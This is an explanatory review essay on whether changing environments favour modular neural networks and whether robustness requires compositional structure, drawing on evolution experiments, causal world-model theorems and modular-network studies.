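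These circuits are also less compositional than they look in diagrams. Each XOR module is wired to its own pair of inputs, so the module for x and y cannot process w and z. The circuit resembles the learner at Hadley's weak level of systematicity, who keeps a separate list of words for each position in a sentence. The circuit also has no rule for putting its modules together in new ways, so mutation and selection have to find each new arrangement.

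### A failed replication

Kashtan and Alon ran a second experiment in 2005, with very small neural networks. The input was an artificial retina of eight pixels, four wide and two high. Certain patterns could appear on the left half and others on the right. The goal alternated between detecting a pattern on both sides (left AND right) and on at least one side (left OR right). The networks reportedly evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined their results.

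*Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) introduces work by a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, on which conditions favour modularity. The team mostly failed to replicate the retina experiment. Its networks were not modular with either fixed or alternating goals, and changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method did not help.

The replication was not exact, since the team used simpler ways of choosing which networks would reproduce. The team argued that this should not matter if the effect is as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested. That is a reasonable argument against the effect's generality, but it leaves open whether the original result was correct under the original conditions. The team also did not repeat the experiment with logic circuits. Parter, Kashtan and Alon provide further support for the circuit results, but this is not independent confirmation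 because Kashtan and Alon also reported the original results.

The team's main explanation for the failure was that repeating one switch selects for networks that can make that switch easily, whether or not they are modular. Suppose a modular network needs three mutations to get from AND to OR, and some tangled network needs only one. If the goal alternates between AND and OR a thousand times, selection favours the tangled network, even though it would be of little use for any other change. Alternatively, the team's version of evolution may have been unable to find the modular solutions.

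Parter and colleagues had already found something similar with pairs of goals that shared no subgoals but had solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between such goals evolved to switch rapidly without becoming modular, and they generally adapted very poorly to new goals. Fast adaptation to a familiar change is therefore weak evidence that a system is modular, and even weaker evidence that it will adapt to an unfamiliar change.

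### What counts as a modular change

The team also tried to define the kind of change that should favour modules, because earlier work had relied on examples. It called a change from one goal to another modular if there are two networks such that:

1. the first does well on the old goal,
2. the second does well on the new goal, and
3. the two have identical parameters everywhere except in one module.

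The alternating circuit goals meet this definition, since a modular circuit for AND and one for OR can be identical except for their final module. Modules might then help because the search for a new solution can be limited to the module that has to change, which might contain only a tenth of the parameters. But the definition does not determine whether evolution will find the modular pair, because a pair of non-modular circuits may be even closer together.

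One reader pointed out a more basic problem with the definition. A large network may be able to do any of its tasks with 10% of its parameters. One could then call that 10% a module, replace its contents for each new goal, and count every possible change as modular. The team accepted this objection. One proposed fix is to discard irrelevant parameters before applying the definition, but that requires a way to identify them.

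Modularity is also hard to measure in a neural network. Q was designed for networks in which a connection is either present or absent, so researchers have to choose how to convert a neural network's weights into such connections. Q also counts strong connections that carry no information because they cancel each other out. The team found that different methods could give conflicting answers about whether the same network was modular. Some of the conflict between experiments may therefore come from how modularity was measured.

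### Goals that never repeat

To prevent networks from specialising in one switch, the team proposed drawing each goal at random from a large set with the same subgoals and never using a goal twice. A tangled network could not benefit from being close to the next solution, because the next goal would be unpredictable. Only the division into subgoals would stay the same. The team recognised that the networks might also learn nothing under these conditions.

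One version of the proposal uses pictures of two handwritten digits, M₁ and M₂. Instead of always giving their sum, a network has to give

a × M₁ + b × M₂

and the experimenter changes the numbers a and b from time to time. The network never receives a and b, so it has to infer them from its errors. A modular solution would recognise each digit separately and combine the results at the end, so that only the last step would need to change.

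A reader of the proposal tried this with ordinary training rather than evolution. One group of networks always learned the plain sum. For the other group, a and b changed every 10 passes through the data, and both were set to 1 for the last 10 of the 100 passes. There were 256 possible pairs of a and b, so repeats were unlikely. The reader then replaced one digit in a picture and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, relative to the overall size of that activity. In a perfectly modular network, activity in the parts that process the other digit would not change.

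The average change was 0.68 for the plain sum and 0.55 for the varying goals, about a fifth lower. The team had predicted a lower value for the varying goals, but the result comes from only about four runs of each kind and leaves out one or two in which the networks failed to learn. It also does not show that the networks had separate modules, because activity could change less for other reasons. The reader was not satisfied with the measure either.

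The team had planned an exact replication and a test of goals that never repeat, but none of the five posts in the series CallumMcDougall introduced is devoted to the results of either. The later posts cover proposals for experiments, better measures of modularity and the mathematics of trained networks. The explanation based on repeated switches therefore remains a plausible conjecture.

### Connection costs

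Modular structure may evolve without a changing environment. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) calls modularly varying goals a leading hypothesis about the evolution of modularity but lists several others. One is that connections take resources to build and maintain, so selection removes unnecessary ones.

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested this idea in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012). They evolved two groups of networks for 25,000 generations on the retina task, with the fixed goal "left AND right". Selection in the first group depended only on performance, while selection in the second also favoured lower connection costs. The second group became significantly more modular, although the environment never changed.

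Clune and his co-authors then switched the goal once, from AND to OR, and the networks with connection costs adapted faster. According to the summary of this finding in *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018), networks evolved for both performance and low cost were more modular and more adaptable to new tasks than those evolved for performance alone.

This is better evidence than the original retina experiment that modules help with unfamiliar changes, because the networks had no chance to specialise in the switch. However, networks with fewer connections also have fewer weights to adjust, so they might adapt faster even if their connections did not form modules. Comparing the modular networks with equally sparse non-modular ones would help to separate the two effects.

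The type of cost is important. In the matrix model, the cost depended on the squares of the entries, which made the tangled solution cheaper. Suppose it depended only on how many entries were not zero. For the goal of turning (1, 1) into (1, 1), four matrices would then be equally cheap, with two connections each:

| Matrix | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | (1, −1) |
| [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | (−1, 1) |
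| [[1, 0], [1, 0]] | (1, 1) |
| [[0, 1], [0, 1]] | (−1, −1) |

Only the first also serves the second goal. A penalty on connections can rule out the fully tangled matrix, but it cannot provide the information that the second goal would have. The retina task is different because the fixed goal already determines which pixels belong together. Deciding whether there is a pattern on the left requires only the pixels on the left, so a network can use fewer connections by keeping the two sides separate.

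The two explanations are compatible. When Clune and his co-authors combined connection costs with alternating goals, the networks became more modular and performed better than with connection costs alone. Connection costs may also matter more in some natural systems than in others. The best evidence that evolution minimises connections comes from blood vessels and nervous systems, where longer connections need more material and energy. It is less obvious that connection costs matter as much for chemical signals inside a bacterium, which also has modular structure.

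### Specialisation

Another explanation is that modularity can evolve when organisms need to do several things in the same environment. All the cells in an animal have nearly the same genes, but liver cells and nerve cells have different ones switched on. Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner simulated this in 2010 with networks of genes that switch each other on and off until they reach a stable pattern. They selected for networks that could produce several patterns from different starting states. *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018), which re-examines their experiment, singles out two theories, this kind of specialisation and modularly varying goals, because the conditions for both are common in nature.

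Modules evolved most readily when the patterns were partly the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network of four genes needs these two patterns:

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C | Gene D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | on | off | on | off |
| Pattern 2 | on | off | off | on |

A and B have the same states in both patterns, while C and D swap theirs. If C and D influence A and B, the swap may disturb the states of A and B, which should stay the same. Removing the connections between the two pairs prevents this and leaves one module that stays constant and another that changes.

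Specialisation favours modules for a similar reason to alternating goals, since in both cases one part has to change while another stays the same. For this reason, the AI Safety Camp team regarded modularly varying goals as a special case of specialisation. However, a circuit evolved by Kashtan and Alon needs a mutation to get from AND to OR, whereas a specialised gene network can produce either of its patterns without one, because the starting state of its genes determines which pattern it reaches. The network therefore needs no further evolution when conditions change, although selection has prepared it only for patterns it has already had to produce.

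## Whether robustness to environmental change requires compositional structure

Modularly varying goals can favour modular structure, but this does not show that a system needs such structure to cope with change. One argument for the stronger claim, which is about compositional structure, has five steps:

1. New conditions are mostly new combinations of factors that recur, such as terrain and load.
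2. With k factors that take n values each, there are n^k possible conditions, and training covers only a few of them.
3. A system therefore cannot succeed in the remaining conditions by looking up past cases.
4. Instead, it must have learned a function that combines the factors as the environment does.
5. So the system must contain separate, reusable parts that correspond to the factors.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since five factors with ten values each give 100,000 conditions and ten such factors give 10 billion. The other steps in the argument are more doubtful, especially the inference from what a system computes to its internal structure.

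### Three terrains and three loads

Suppose a delivery robot has to predict how much energy a trip will cost. Crossing a road costs 1, grass 3 and mud 6. A light load adds 2 and a heavy load adds 5. The robot has tried five of the nine combinations:

| | No load | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grass | 3 | ? | ? |
| Mud | 6 | ? | ? |

If the robot assumes that costs add, these five cells determine the other four. On the road, a heavy load raises the cost from 1 to 6, so in mud it should raise the cost from 6 to 11. For k factors with n values each, an additive rule needs 1 + k(n − 1) examples, one for the baseline and one for each other value of each factor. With five factors and ten values each, 46 well-chosen examples determine all 100,000 conditions.

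Whether the robot can separate the effects of terrain and load depends on which combinations it has tried. Suppose it had instead tried road and grass with no load and with a light load, and mud only with a heavy load. It could learn that mud and the heavy load together contribute 11, but not how much of this comes from the mud. Redhardt and colleagues' networks needed connected training combinations for the same reason.

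Now suppose that a heavy load makes the wheels sink into the mud, so the true cost is 18. The five training cells are unchanged, so the additive rule still predicts 11. Addition is also not the only simple rule that fits these cells. Multiplying the terrain's cost by 1, 3 or 6, depending on the load, gets all five right too, but predicts 36 for mud with a heavy load.

Addition and multiplication both use reusable parts, but both are wrong here. Compositional structure therefore gives robustness only if it matches the structure of the environment. The robot needs other information to choose a rule, such as knowledge of physics or the result of a trip that tests one of the missing cells.

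### Changes and tasks outside the argument

Some changes introduce new parts. If it snows for the first time, the robot cannot work out the cost of snow from the costs of road, grass and mud. Compositional structure can still help it adapt. If costs add, the robot can make one trip over snow without a load and then work out the cost of crossing snow with either load. A robot that stores each combination separately would need three trips.

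Other changes affect every factor at once. If a worn motor doubles the correct value for every trip, the robot only has to double its final answer, so separate parts for terrain and load make little difference. If frost changes the contribution of every terrain and load by a different amount, all the old values are wrong. The additive rule reduces the number of trips needed to relearn the table from nine to five, but does not help with the first trip after the change.

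A system can also be robust by relearning. If conditions rarely change and mistakes do little harm, the robot can try all nine combinations again after every change. This contradicts the broader claim that a system can stay competent only if it has compositional structure, but not an argument about zero-shot performance, since relearning is a form of adaptation.

A system can sometimes also cope with change by ignoring what varies. A thermostat copes with new combinations of weather, open windows and people in the room because it responds only to the temperature. This strategy fails if the effect of the thermostat's own signal changes. In an example from Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater responds to a cold room by making it colder.

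Past cases can be enough even for a new combination if the task needs little precision. The trips most similar to mud with a heavy load are mud with no load and road with a heavy load, which both cost 6. A robot that predicted 6 would be far from the true cost, whether that was 11 or 18. But if it only had to decide whether the trip would cost more than 5, it would be right in either case.

### Conditions for predicting new combinations

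A learner may generalise by addition without being given an additive rule. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove this for kernel models. A kernel model predicts by adding up contributions from its training examples, weighted according to how similar each example is to the new input. Such models approximate some neural networks, particularly very wide ones.

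Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. For an input with two parts, the model's prediction then has the form

- f₁(first part) + f₂(second part) + f₁₂(the pair), if the pair was in the training data
- f₁(first part) + f₂(second part), if the pair is new

The pair term lets the model fit any training data, including a cost of 18 for mud with a heavy load. But the model has no such term for new pairs, so it can only add the separate contributions of their parts. It therefore cannot generalise on tasks such as inferring that A is equivalent to C when A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C.

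Even when addition is correct, the model can get the amounts wrong. In one task, each part stood for a number from −4 to 4 and the model had to give the sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that its answers for new pairs equal the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values that the training data combine with every other value. S measures how strongly the model's representation encodes each single part, from 0 if it encodes only whole pairs to 1/2 if it encodes only single parts. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model gives 3.33 for 3 + 2. With p = 3, m rises to 0.86 and the model gives about 4.3.

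The error arises because the pair term accounts for part of the training answers, so the terms for the single parts account for too little. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In the extreme case, where S = 0, the model is a look-up table and gives 0 for every new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that networks with random weights and ReLU units approach this extreme as they get deeper.

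Ordinary deep networks trained on images showed a similar pattern. Their answers for new pairs were too close to zero, and the error shrank as the training data included more combinations. The networks also took shortcuts in another task, where a context cue determined which of two features mattered. When the training data left out a large block of combinations, the context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers, and the networks scored below chance on the missing block. The theory predicted these failures but not their exact size, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test it on large language models.

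A model that can only add the factors' effects when there are two factors can still learn an interaction between two of them when there is a third. Suppose the robot has crossed mud with a heavy load by day but not at night. The pair "mud, heavy load" was in its training data, so a kernel model can in principle apply the extra difficulty of sinking to night crossings.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, give a condition that allows much more complex interactions. They describe an image as the product of a hierarchy of concepts, in which a separate module generates each lower-level concept from a few inputs. They prove that a new combination is predictable if, for every module, some training combination already covered that module's inputs, and this can be a different training combination for each module. For instance, a model could learn from pictures of chickens how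 a beak picks up rice, learn from pictures of peacocks about colourful tails, and combine the two into a peacock eating rice.

The same reasoning could give the robot the right answer, 18. Suppose sinking depends only on weight and the softness of the ground, and the robot has carried a heavy load over wet sand as soft as the mud. Its training then covers the inputs needed to predict sinking, even though it has never crossed mud with a heavy load. If sinking also depended on tyre pressure and speed, the robot would be less likely to have encountered the right combination of inputs in training. Kong and colleagues therefore argue that generalisation is easier when each module has few inputs.

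This helps only if the learner finds the right modules. Kong and colleagues prove that a learner can recover them from images paired with descriptions, but only under strong conditions. For example, concepts at the same level must not influence each other directly. The theorem also gives a sufficient condition for predicting new combinations, so it does not prove that every successful system uses modules.

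Their experiments are weaker evidence than the theorems. They built an image generator, HierDiff, which scored 79.3 on a benchmark of detailed prompts, compared with 74.9 for the best earlier method in the main comparison. But the benchmark does not control which combinations were in the training data. Removing the part of the method that discourages unnecessary interactions had mixed effects, and slightly improved the scores for objects and for relations between them.

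### Computing the right function without separate parts

Even if the robot has to compute the correct cost of all nine combinations, it does not need separate parts for terrain and load, because a table with nine entries gives the same answers. A designer could write the table, or the robot could fill it in by trying every combination. A program with an additive rule could also calculate the entries, copy them to the robot and delete itself. In that case, producing the robot would have required composition, but the robot itself would have no compositional structure.

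The last step of the argument is therefore plausible only when resources are limited. A computer can store the 100,000 entries for five factors with ten values each, but 20 such factors would require 10²⁰ entries. Limited training data have a similar effect, because a learner trained on only 46 combinations needs some way to generalise to the rest.

Even under these limits, the parts need not be modules. Let t be the cost of the terrain and l the extra cost of the load. A network could have two units:

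- u₁ = t + 2l
- u₂ = 2t + l

The network's output is (u₁ + u₂) / 3, which equals t + l. For mud with a heavy load, the units' values are 16 and 17, and the output is 11. Each unit depends on both terrain and load, so the network has no terrain module. It is still compositional, like a scheme that represents a phrase by adding its words' vectors.

Reusable parts can make a large difference when training is limited, but their effect is hard to isolate. Panayiotou and Simsek (2024), in *Curricula for Learning Robust Policies with Factored State Representations in Changing Environments*, tested this in a grid game where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The size of the grid and the positions of the start, goal and holes can all change. One agent received the whole grid, while another received a factored state, which describes the situation with separate variables.

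After training on 15 grids, only the agent with the factored state could cope with random new ones, though it made 4.5 times as many moves as an optimal agent. When trained on only one grid, it solved about a quarter of the new grids.

However, the comparison was unequal because the factored state included the distances to the goal from the neighbouring squares. An agent given this state could act optimally by moving to whichever square was closest to the goal, while the other agent had to work out a route. The experiment shows that a good description of the situation can reduce the training an agent needs, but the advantage may have come from the distances rather than from the separate variables.

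### A theorem about robust agents

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) comes closest to proving that robustness requires compositional structure. In the paper's setup, an agent makes a decision and receives a score, called utility. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its direct causes.

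Each table describes a separate mechanism. An intervention on one variable, such as watering a field instead of waiting for rain, replaces the mechanism for that variable and leaves the others unchanged. Such a model has compositional structure because the same mechanisms recombine under different interventions.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect its utility. Predicting the weather meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
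- No single policy (rule for making decisions) is best under every distribution of the environment's variables. This excludes agents that can succeed by ignoring what varies.
- The agent does well under every "local" intervention, which sets or transforms a variable without reference to the others. It also copes with random mixtures of these interventions and with the loss of some of its observations.
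- The agent knows which intervention has taken place and does not retrain.
- The person studying the agent knows its utility function and the list of variables.

Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, the agent's optimal decisions determine the causal structure and probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

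If the agent's regret (the utility it loses compared with the best policy) is small, its decisions still determine an approximate causal model. The model's error grows in proportion to this small regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such interventions.

### How decisions reveal a causal model

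The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the robot must choose between a road that costs 4 and a field that costs 1 when dry and 9 when muddy. It cannot see the field. An experimenter who wants to know how likely mud is after rain, a probability p, can proceed as follows:

1. Tell the robot that it will rain with probability q, and that otherwise someone will keep the field dry.
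2. Work out the expected cost of the field, which is 1 + 8pq.
3. Raise q from 0 until the robot switches to the road. At that point the two routes cost the same, so 1 + 8pq = 4.
4. Solve for p. If the robot switches at q = 0.5, p is 0.75.

The experimenter then does the same for dry weather, telling the robot that with probability q there will be no rain, and that otherwise someone will make the field muddy. If the robot switches from the road to the field at q = 0.69, the probability of mud without rain is about 0.1. Since this is much lower than 0.75, rain must cause mud. The experimenter can recover the rest of the model by repeating the procedure for other variables.

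### Why a recoverable model need not be an internal part

This theorem is good support for the fourth step of the argument, because an agent that copes with every such intervention must respond as if it combined causes the way the environment does. But the procedure uses only the robot's decisions. A robot that looked up the right route for each announcement in a huge table would switch at the same points, and the experimenter would recover the same probabilities.

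Richens and Everitt say that an agent of this kind must have "learned" a causal model, but explain that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one. Levine also stresses that the theorem implies nothing about whether or how the agent represents the model internally. Panayiotou and Simsek therefore overstate the result when they write that it implies a factored representation.

The theorem also assumes that the agent already succeeds under all the interventions, whereas the five-step argument is about an agent that has trained on only a few conditions. Such an agent may have no way to find the right model. Data on rain and mud show how often they occur together, but not necessarily which causes the other. An agent that thinks mud causes rain will expect rain when someone waters the field. Richens and Everitt point out that learning to cope with new conditions can therefore include a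 hidden problem of working out causes from data. The robot faced a similar problem when it could not choose between addition and multiplication from five cells.

Real agents do not cope with every intervention on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes need only part of the causal model. The theorem also does not cover changes to the set of variables, such as the first snowfall. The procedure for recovering the model assumes unlimited access to the agent's policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments it would take to recover the model from individual actions.

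### Later versions of the theorem

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the restriction that decisions cannot affect the environment. Its result covers cases such as an industrial robot that moves around and transforms products. The paper also shows how to apply the result to a series of decisions in an environment the agent can only partly observe.

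The original theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, but its conclusion also applies to agents that can cope without knowing. Such an agent could also cope if it were told, by ignoring the information. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a planning method for unknown changes, in which the agent tracks how likely each possible change and each possible state of the environment is. The method uses a factored state, but its designers chose this, so it is not evidence that every robust agent needs one.

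Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many goals in a fixed environment. They prove that such an agent's policy contains enough information to work out how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The method is again to find where the agent's choice switches. For example, the agent might have to commit to one of two goals, either that an action succeeds at most k times in ten attempts or that it succeeds more than k times. If the agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from k = 7, the action's probability of success is roughly 0.7.

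For a transition with probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can pursue, and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the limit rises only to 0.14, so even the policy of an agent that often fails at long tasks must contain a fairly accurate model. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need a model.

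Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a model with a low average error.

This result does not show that agents need compositional structure, because an agent can need a world model without needing a compositional one. The recovered model lists the probabilities of moving between whole states, so it could treat "mud with a heavy load" as a single state with no parts. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing whether one part of the current state influences another. It needs this knowledge only to cope with changes to the environment itself.

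*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to agents that have incomplete information or act partly at random. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also covers both cases and requires only that the agent have low average regret. Since the agent may have to remember what it can no longer observe, Nayebi asks which past situations it must distinguish in memory. If two situations call for opposite bets on the same question, an agent that remembers them as the same will get at least one bet wrong.

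Nayebi uses this to derive what he calls informational modularity. Suppose an agent's tasks fall into separate groups, such as questions about terrain and questions about loads. If its average regret is low, its memory must keep the distinctions that matter within each group. The guarantee is weaker for groups that come up less often. With an average regret of 0.01 and outcomes that are at least 75% predictable, the bound on how often the agent merges situations it should distinguish is 6% for a group that makes up half the tasks, but 30% for one that makes up a tenth. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

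Despite its name, informational modularity does not require modular structure. A robot could store each of the nine combinations of terrain and load as an arbitrary number from 1 to 9. Its memory would preserve every distinction between terrains and between loads, but no part of it would represent the terrain or the load separately.

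## Experiments with modular networks under recombined conditions

Theorems about ideal agents do not show how well a network with limited training performs when familiar conditions are recombined. Researchers can test this by training modular and ordinary networks on the same few conditions, then testing them on combinations of those conditions. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the reasons to expect modular networks to do better. One is that no single design suits every problem, which favours specialised modules for parts of problems. Salatiello defines a modular network as a set of modules with a routing function, which chooses the modules to use for a given input, and an aggregation function, which combines their outputs.

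Even if built-in modules help, modules may not form by themselves during training. They may also be unnecessary, because an ordinary network might do just as well with more units or more varied data.

### Combinations of image corruptions

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained networks to classify images with one corruption at a time and tested them on images with several. The six corruptions were a change of contrast, blur, random noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation and a swirl. The networks also trained on clean images, making seven training conditions. Like the delivery robot's five trips, these consisted of a baseline and single changes to it.

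The order of corruptions can matter, because blurring a noisy image is different from adding noise to a blurred one. Six corruptions can therefore form 1,950 sequences of two or more. Mason and colleagues tested 160 of them: all 30 sequences of two, 40 of three, and 30 each of four, five and six. They used three data sets, containing respectively 47 classes of handwritten characters, 10 classes of objects and the faces of 388 people.

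They compared three methods:

- **Ordinary training.** One network learns to classify images from all seven conditions.
- **Training for invariance.** This adds a second objective, which rewards the network for representing different versions of the same image by similar vectors, and different images by dissimilar ones.
- **A modular design.** The researchers train a network on clean images and freeze its weights. For each corruption, they then train a module (one or more extra layers) to turn the network's internal vector for a corrupted image into its vector for the clean image. If a test image is both blurred and inverted, they insert both modules.

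On single corruptions, all three methods did almost as well as a network trained and tested on clean images. On combinations of corruptions, the modular design had the highest average accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons (three data sets, each with two to six corruptions). The exception was faces with two corruptions, where training for invariance did slightly better.

The two non-modular methods scored far above chance with two corruptions, but rarely above chance with five or six. Part of this decline is unavoidable because some corruptions destroy information. Inverting the colours and rotating the image destroy none, yet neither non-modular method matched its clean-image accuracy on any pair of corruptions.

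Surprisingly, training for invariance improved only slightly on ordinary training. Invariance to blur and to a change of contrast separately does not guarantee invariance to both together. Mason and colleagues give the example of a unit whose activity, on images of the class it responded to most, was between 0.955 and 1 for clean images and for either corruption alone, but only 0.638 for both. In general, they found no consistent link between how similarly a network responded to single corruptions and how accurate it was on combinations.

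### What the modular design was given

The modular design had an important advantage because the researchers used their knowledge of which corruptions each test image contained to insert the right modules. In Salatiello's terms, they did the routing themselves. The other networks received only the image. A fairer comparison would either give an ordinary network the list of corruptions or make the modular network choose its own modules.

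The researchers also knew in advance which parts made up the disturbances, because they had created them, and they built one module for each part. Mason and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a manageable set of basic changes could account for all natural images. Their experiment therefore shows that modules can help when the designer already knows the parts, but not that a network could find them itself.

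The results also depended on chance. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment three times and based their main results on the run they considered most instructive. The modular design's results varied much more between runs than those of the other designs, and in another run it did substantially worse on faces. This was mainly because the researchers chose positions for the modules that worked well for single corruptions, but some of these positions worked badly for combinations.

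They also tried a more separate design, in which each corruption had its own complete network to turn the corrupted image back into a clean one. Chains of these networks did relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions but often did better than all the other methods on images with more. It is therefore unclear how separate the modules should be. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, likewise found that the degree of modularity strongly affected how well networks generalised when answering questions about images.

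### Modules that match the task

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, tested modules without specifying which ones the network should use. Each input joined six small photographs, and the network had to classify all of them. In one version, the test used combinations of classes that never occurred in training. The table gives the share of photographs classified correctly; guessing would score 10%.

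| Network | Ordinary test | New combinations of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Not modular | 42.92% | 42.56% |
| Modular | 45.66% | 45.26% |
| Modular, with aligned modules | 50.49% | 49.90% |

Boopathy and colleagues aligned the modules with a procedure that sets their starting weights before ordinary training. The procedure searches for weights that would let the modules fit the training data with small parameters, and in this task it made each module sensitive to a single photograph.

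The modular networks did better on new combinations, but by almost the same margin as on the ordinary test. Holding out combinations lowered every network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. More than a third of the ordinary test inputs would also have had a new sequence of classes by chance, but this is too few to hide a large effect. The modules seem to have helped mainly by making better use of the training data. They shared weights, so what the network learned from a photograph in one position could apply in the other five.

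In another task, where the answer was a sum of sine waves, an ordinary network needed fewer examples than a modular one without alignment. But in a variant of that task, the unaligned modular network had an average error of 0.56, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary one. Boopathy and colleagues also proved that, under strong assumptions, the number of examples a modular network needs does not grow with the number of input dimensions. In practice the number did grow, which they attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

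Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, give a clearer example of modules helping with new combinations. A network received two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and had to compute

exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

The two numbers always had the same sign in training and opposite signs in the test. The modular network processed each number in a separate block before combining the results, and was nearly as accurate on the test as in training. A fully connected network of the same size did much worse on the test. It could have matched the modular network if some of its weights had been zero, but training did not produce those weights.

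Even the modular network failed in two or three runs out of 20. In those runs, it learned a function that was correct for all the training data but wrong when the signs differed. The training data never combined positive with negative numbers, so they did not determine how the two groups fit together.

Fully separating the attributes of an image can make a network much larger. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models* (2025), a study that trained more than 5,000 image-recognition models, reports that it increased the number of parameters by 600%. A new design, Attribute Invariant Networks, needed only 16% more parameters and improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines. Much of the benefit may therefore be available without a separate network for each attribute.

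### Whether modules specialise by themselves

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained small networks with two modules to find out when modules take on separate jobs without being assigned them. In the basic design, each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether exactly one of them was odd. The modules could solve this by each recognising its own digit and sending the other a signal for whether that digit was odd or even.

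Béna and Goodman varied p, the share of possible connections between the modules that were present. For this design, the modularity score Q is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The maximum of the modularity measure Q is 0.5 here. With 25 units in each module, there are 625 possible connections between the modules in each direction. With 69 of them present, Q is still slightly above 0.4, which is very modular by the usual standards.

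To measure specialisation, the researchers tested how well a probe could identify each digit from each module and how removing a module affected recognition. They also compared a module's activity across inputs in which one digit stayed the same. All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4. Specialisation rose sharply only when very few connections remained.

It also depended on other conditions:

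- **The environment.** The modules specialised when the two digits varied independently. When the digits were usually the same, each module could learn about both from its own image, and specialisation disappeared.
- **Resources.** Specialisation was stronger with few units or few connections. When both modules received both images, they specialised only if they were too small to recognise two digits each.
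- **The design.** Separate inputs and a narrow layer before the output both increased specialisation. If each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions and so had to recognise both digits.

Scarce connections have a similar effect to connection costs in evolved networks. However, a module in a trained network could be specialised at one moment and not at the next. When the modules exchanged a lot of information, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate.

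Béna and Goodman did not test new combinations of familiar tasks. They note that networks with specialised modules do not always use them compositionally, so specialisation alone would not show that a network can recombine what it has learned.

Qian and colleagues found that modules also emerge when a unit's noise increases with its activity. They trained fully connected networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. With this kind of noise, the networks developed four separate channels, but with no noise, or noise of constant size, they mixed the inputs. A network that mixes inputs has to cancel out the irrelevant ones later, and noise makes the cancellation inexact. A penalty on the product of a unit's squared activity and its squared outgoing weights had the same effect without noise.

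But the separate channels emerged only with enough training data, and the amount needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that it is roughly proportional to

D × m^D

where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed to cover one input. If m is 10, four inputs would need around 40,000 examples. A network with the right four channels built in might need only about 10, since it could learn all four functions from the same examples.

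The argument that robustness requires compositional structure assumes that training covers only a small share of the possible conditions. Built-in modules can help in that situation, but the modules in this experiment emerged only after the data had covered the range of inputs fairly densely, when there is much less need to generalise.

### When modules generalise systematically

Even specialised modules may divide a task in the wrong place. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) analysed this mathematically for linear networks, which have no non-linear step such as ReLU. Their simplest example has eight objects, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. The network receives these three features and a separate label identifying the object. It must produce a series of turns, which depend only on the features, and a memorised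 behaviour that is unique to the object.

The memorised behaviours require training on all eight objects. The turns require only three, provided that no two are exact opposites, such as a small red circle and a large blue square, because opposite objects provide the same information in a linear network. Three objects chosen at random meet this condition 57% of the time, and four include a suitable three 91% of the time. A network that learned the turns from the features alone could therefore usually generalise from half the objects to the rest.

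Jarvis and colleagues proved that an ordinary linear network does not learn this rule, although the network could represent it. In the training data, an object's label predicts the turns as well as its features do, so the network relies on both. A new object's label was never active in training, so the part of the answer that should come from the label is missing. This resembles the memorisation leak that Lippl and Stachenfeld found in kernel models.

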